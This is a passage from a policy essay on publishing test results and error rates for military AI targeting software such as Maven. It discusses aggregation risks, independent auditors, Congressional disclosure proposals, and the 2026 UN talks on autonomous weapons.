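Publication could also make the tests worse, which would hurt soldiers as well as the public. Suppose two programmes each have software that finds 90 per cent of vehicles in easy conditions and 50 per cent in hard ones. One team tests it on 100 vehicles in each condition and publishes a recall of 70 per cent. The other tests it on 180 vehicles in easy conditions and 20 in hard ones, and publishes 86 per cent. A legislator who compared the two figures might cut the programme that had tested more honestly, and its managers would learn to choose an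 easier test.

Officials also have reason to fear that others will misreport what they disclose, as Military Times did with the score from General Simpson's experiment.

These arguments are convincing reasons not to publish a system's recall for each kind of terrain and weather, but much weaker reasons to withhold the tester's name or a list of waivers, which would give an enemy almost nothing to act on.

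### Ways to limit the harm

Governments can remove most of the incentive to test gently by reporting results for familiar and changed conditions separately, as in the Heron example. Both programmes would then report about 90 and 50 per cent, and readers could see that one of them based its lower figure on only 20 hard trials. It would also help if an independent tester chose the conditions, and if governments published only operational results. Engineers could then look for faults during development without worrying about bad publicity.

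Delaying publication protects some secrets better than others. Maven has changed so quickly that a two-year-old list of its errors might be of little use to an enemy. But retraining doesn't remove every weakness. A steep viewing angle changes a vehicle's radar echo regardless of the software, and an army that had no pictures of a new launcher two years ago may still have none. Delay also makes the figures less useful to the public.

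Aggregation, or combining results from several conditions, hides individual weak spots, but exact totals can reveal them when disclosures are compared. Suppose Heron's first disclosure reports that it found 144 of 240 targets in changed conditions. The next year's disclosure adds 60 targets in a newly tested jungle and reports a total of 150 of 300. If the earlier results are still included and haven't changed, anyone can subtract to learn that Heron found only 6 of the 60 jungle targets. If both disclosures instead gave the score as a band of 50 to 70 per cent, the jungle score could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. The specimen uses bands for this reason, and a government should also check each new disclosure against its old ones.

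Another approach is to let auditors with security clearances see everything and publish only a verdict. American law already takes this approach for major weapons. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), the director of the operational test office must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. That wording suits AI well because it limits the verdict to the version that was tested.

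An auditor's verdict that software is "effective" is hard to interpret without a public standard, since the auditor might require 60 per cent recall or 95. Auditors could instead check officials' public claims. If a general claims 90 per cent accuracy, an auditor could report whether the classified results support that figure, which would reveal nothing beyond what the general had already said. Auditors also need enough staff and secure rooms, and the cuts at the Pentagon's test office reduced both.

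Governments can also report in secret to legislators, who control the budget and can demand changes. This reveals the least to an enemy, but legislators can't explain a classified finding to voters, and they depend on officials to send them the information.

Makers could publish scores on a public benchmark without revealing how their products did in secret tests. CSIS proposes a shared repository of defence benchmarks, built with universities, nonprofits and companies, and would open some of the measures to outside scrutiny. The scores would still have the usual limits of proxy data, and makers would be tempted to tune their products to the benchmark.

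### How other disclosure rules have fared

The operational test office's unclassified annual reports are the closest existing model for disclosure, but they have proved easy to withdraw. By 31 July 2026, all of them had disappeared from the office's website, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter quotes a law that requires the office to give Congress an unrestricted version whenever the main report is classified or controlled. The lawmakers say Congress also meant the public to have that version, but the passage they quote requires only that Congress receive it. A future disclosure law would be stronger if it explicitly required publication by a set date.

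Missile defence shows that a government can publish failures for years without giving up a programme. The US Missile Defense Agency announces the outcome of its intercept tests, and by the end of 2023 its ground-based interceptors, which are meant to stop long-range missiles, had hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 attempts. But in 2002 the Pentagon began to classify details of the targets and decoys, so outsiders can't easily judge how closely a test resembled an attack. Error rates for an AI system would be similarly hard to interpret if a government published them without the operating conditions.

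Civil aviation has a better record, partly because its investigators don't assign blame. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and call for a public final report, within 12 months if possible. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for companies and crews to be frank. The US Air Force adapted the idea by running a confidential safety investigation alongside a separate inquiry whose report it can release. The same split could work for AI-assisted strikes, and would have let the Pentagon publish an account of Minab while protecting confidential testimony. Unlike an airliner crash, however, a strike on the wrong vehicle may never come to the military's attention.

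Automated cars may be a closer technical match. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) expects AI weapons to share these cars' reliability problems, including poor handling of uncertainty and failures that stay hidden until certain conditions trigger them. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and it publishes the data, though companies can ask to keep some details confidential. The Heron disclosure gives the number of missions because the crash reports omit the total distance driven, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them alone.

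Companies can also leave things out of their reports. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise failed to tell the regulator that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The omission was discovered because video existed and other agencies were investigating. An army that reports its own errors in a war zone faces much less outside checking.

The Pentagon began sending Congress yearly reports on civilian casualties in 2018. For 2020, it counted 23 civilian deaths from American operations, while the lowest estimate from the monitoring group Airwars was 102. Part of the gap comes from different standards for which allegations to believe. The reports would still be a convenient place to record whether AI had helped select each target, which would let researchers begin to compare strikes made with and without Maven.

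### Proposals in Congress

The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth on 12 August 2026 asked him to put the test office's reports back online and resume publishing them. They also sent 26 questions to be answered within two weeks. They asked, among other things, which programmes the office had stopped overseeing, what criteria it had used to choose them, and whether the armed services or defence companies had helped to choose. The answers would show which systems still face independent testing without revealing anything about how those systems perform.

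In a July letter, more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for an unclassified version of the Minab findings within a week and a plan listing specific corrective actions, Stewart and Ali reported. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. The corrective actions may be more useful than the findings because some would be safe to publish and easy for auditors to check, such as a commitment to display the age of every target record.

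The annual defence bill could compel an answer, which letters can't do. The Senate committee's June draft would already require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses, which it must do before it can publish a count. A short additional clause could require it to publish an unclassified total each year.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text and the House released a version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still disagreed on some issues. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Published standards, if specific enough, could give an auditor's verdict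 meaning it would otherwise lack.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also discussed testing under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), says that states "should" make sure they understand these weapons' capabilities and limitations through testing, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". It says they should also review changes that significantly affect how the weapons select targets, which would cover some retraining.

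The draft sets no error rate or sample size, and it doesn't require the testers to be independent. It encourages states to share how they conduct legal reviews, but sharing would be voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Inquiries into incidents would be internal. A state could therefore comply fully without publishing anything. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called for the draft to become legally binding. That would make testing compulsory but wouldn't make the results public.

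In September, on the last day of the expert group's talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted, the Washington Post reported. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the story, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), these included a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft used neither "predictable" nor "reliable", so the words had presumably been added during 2026. The US holds that humanitarian law already provides a framework, and Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that Washington preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty.

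Neither of the two words came with a measure, so their loss matters less than it may seem. A weapon that consistently finds 60 per cent of its targets is predictable, and a state could call it reliable too. But the words would have given other governments grounds to ask for evidence. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

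The report also does not make clear which systems the text covers. It describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari, notes that a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon just because it could feed into one. On that reading, target-recognition software might need a legal review even if its makers built it for analysts. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it didn't require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The Heron disclosure would not conflict with that condition.

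In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Decisions require consensus, and the members didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one. Løvold, a treaty advocate critical of the outcome, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that "negotiate" became "elaborate" in the early hours of the last day and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward after more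 than ten years of talks.

The new mandate allows members to restore the language on reliability. A state that wants disclosure could also propose that members report who tests their weapons and when, but any one member could block that proposal. A separate UN consultation covers military AI more broadly, including software that helps people choose targets, so it may be a better place to discuss systems like Maven. The United States did not attend the consultation's June meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).
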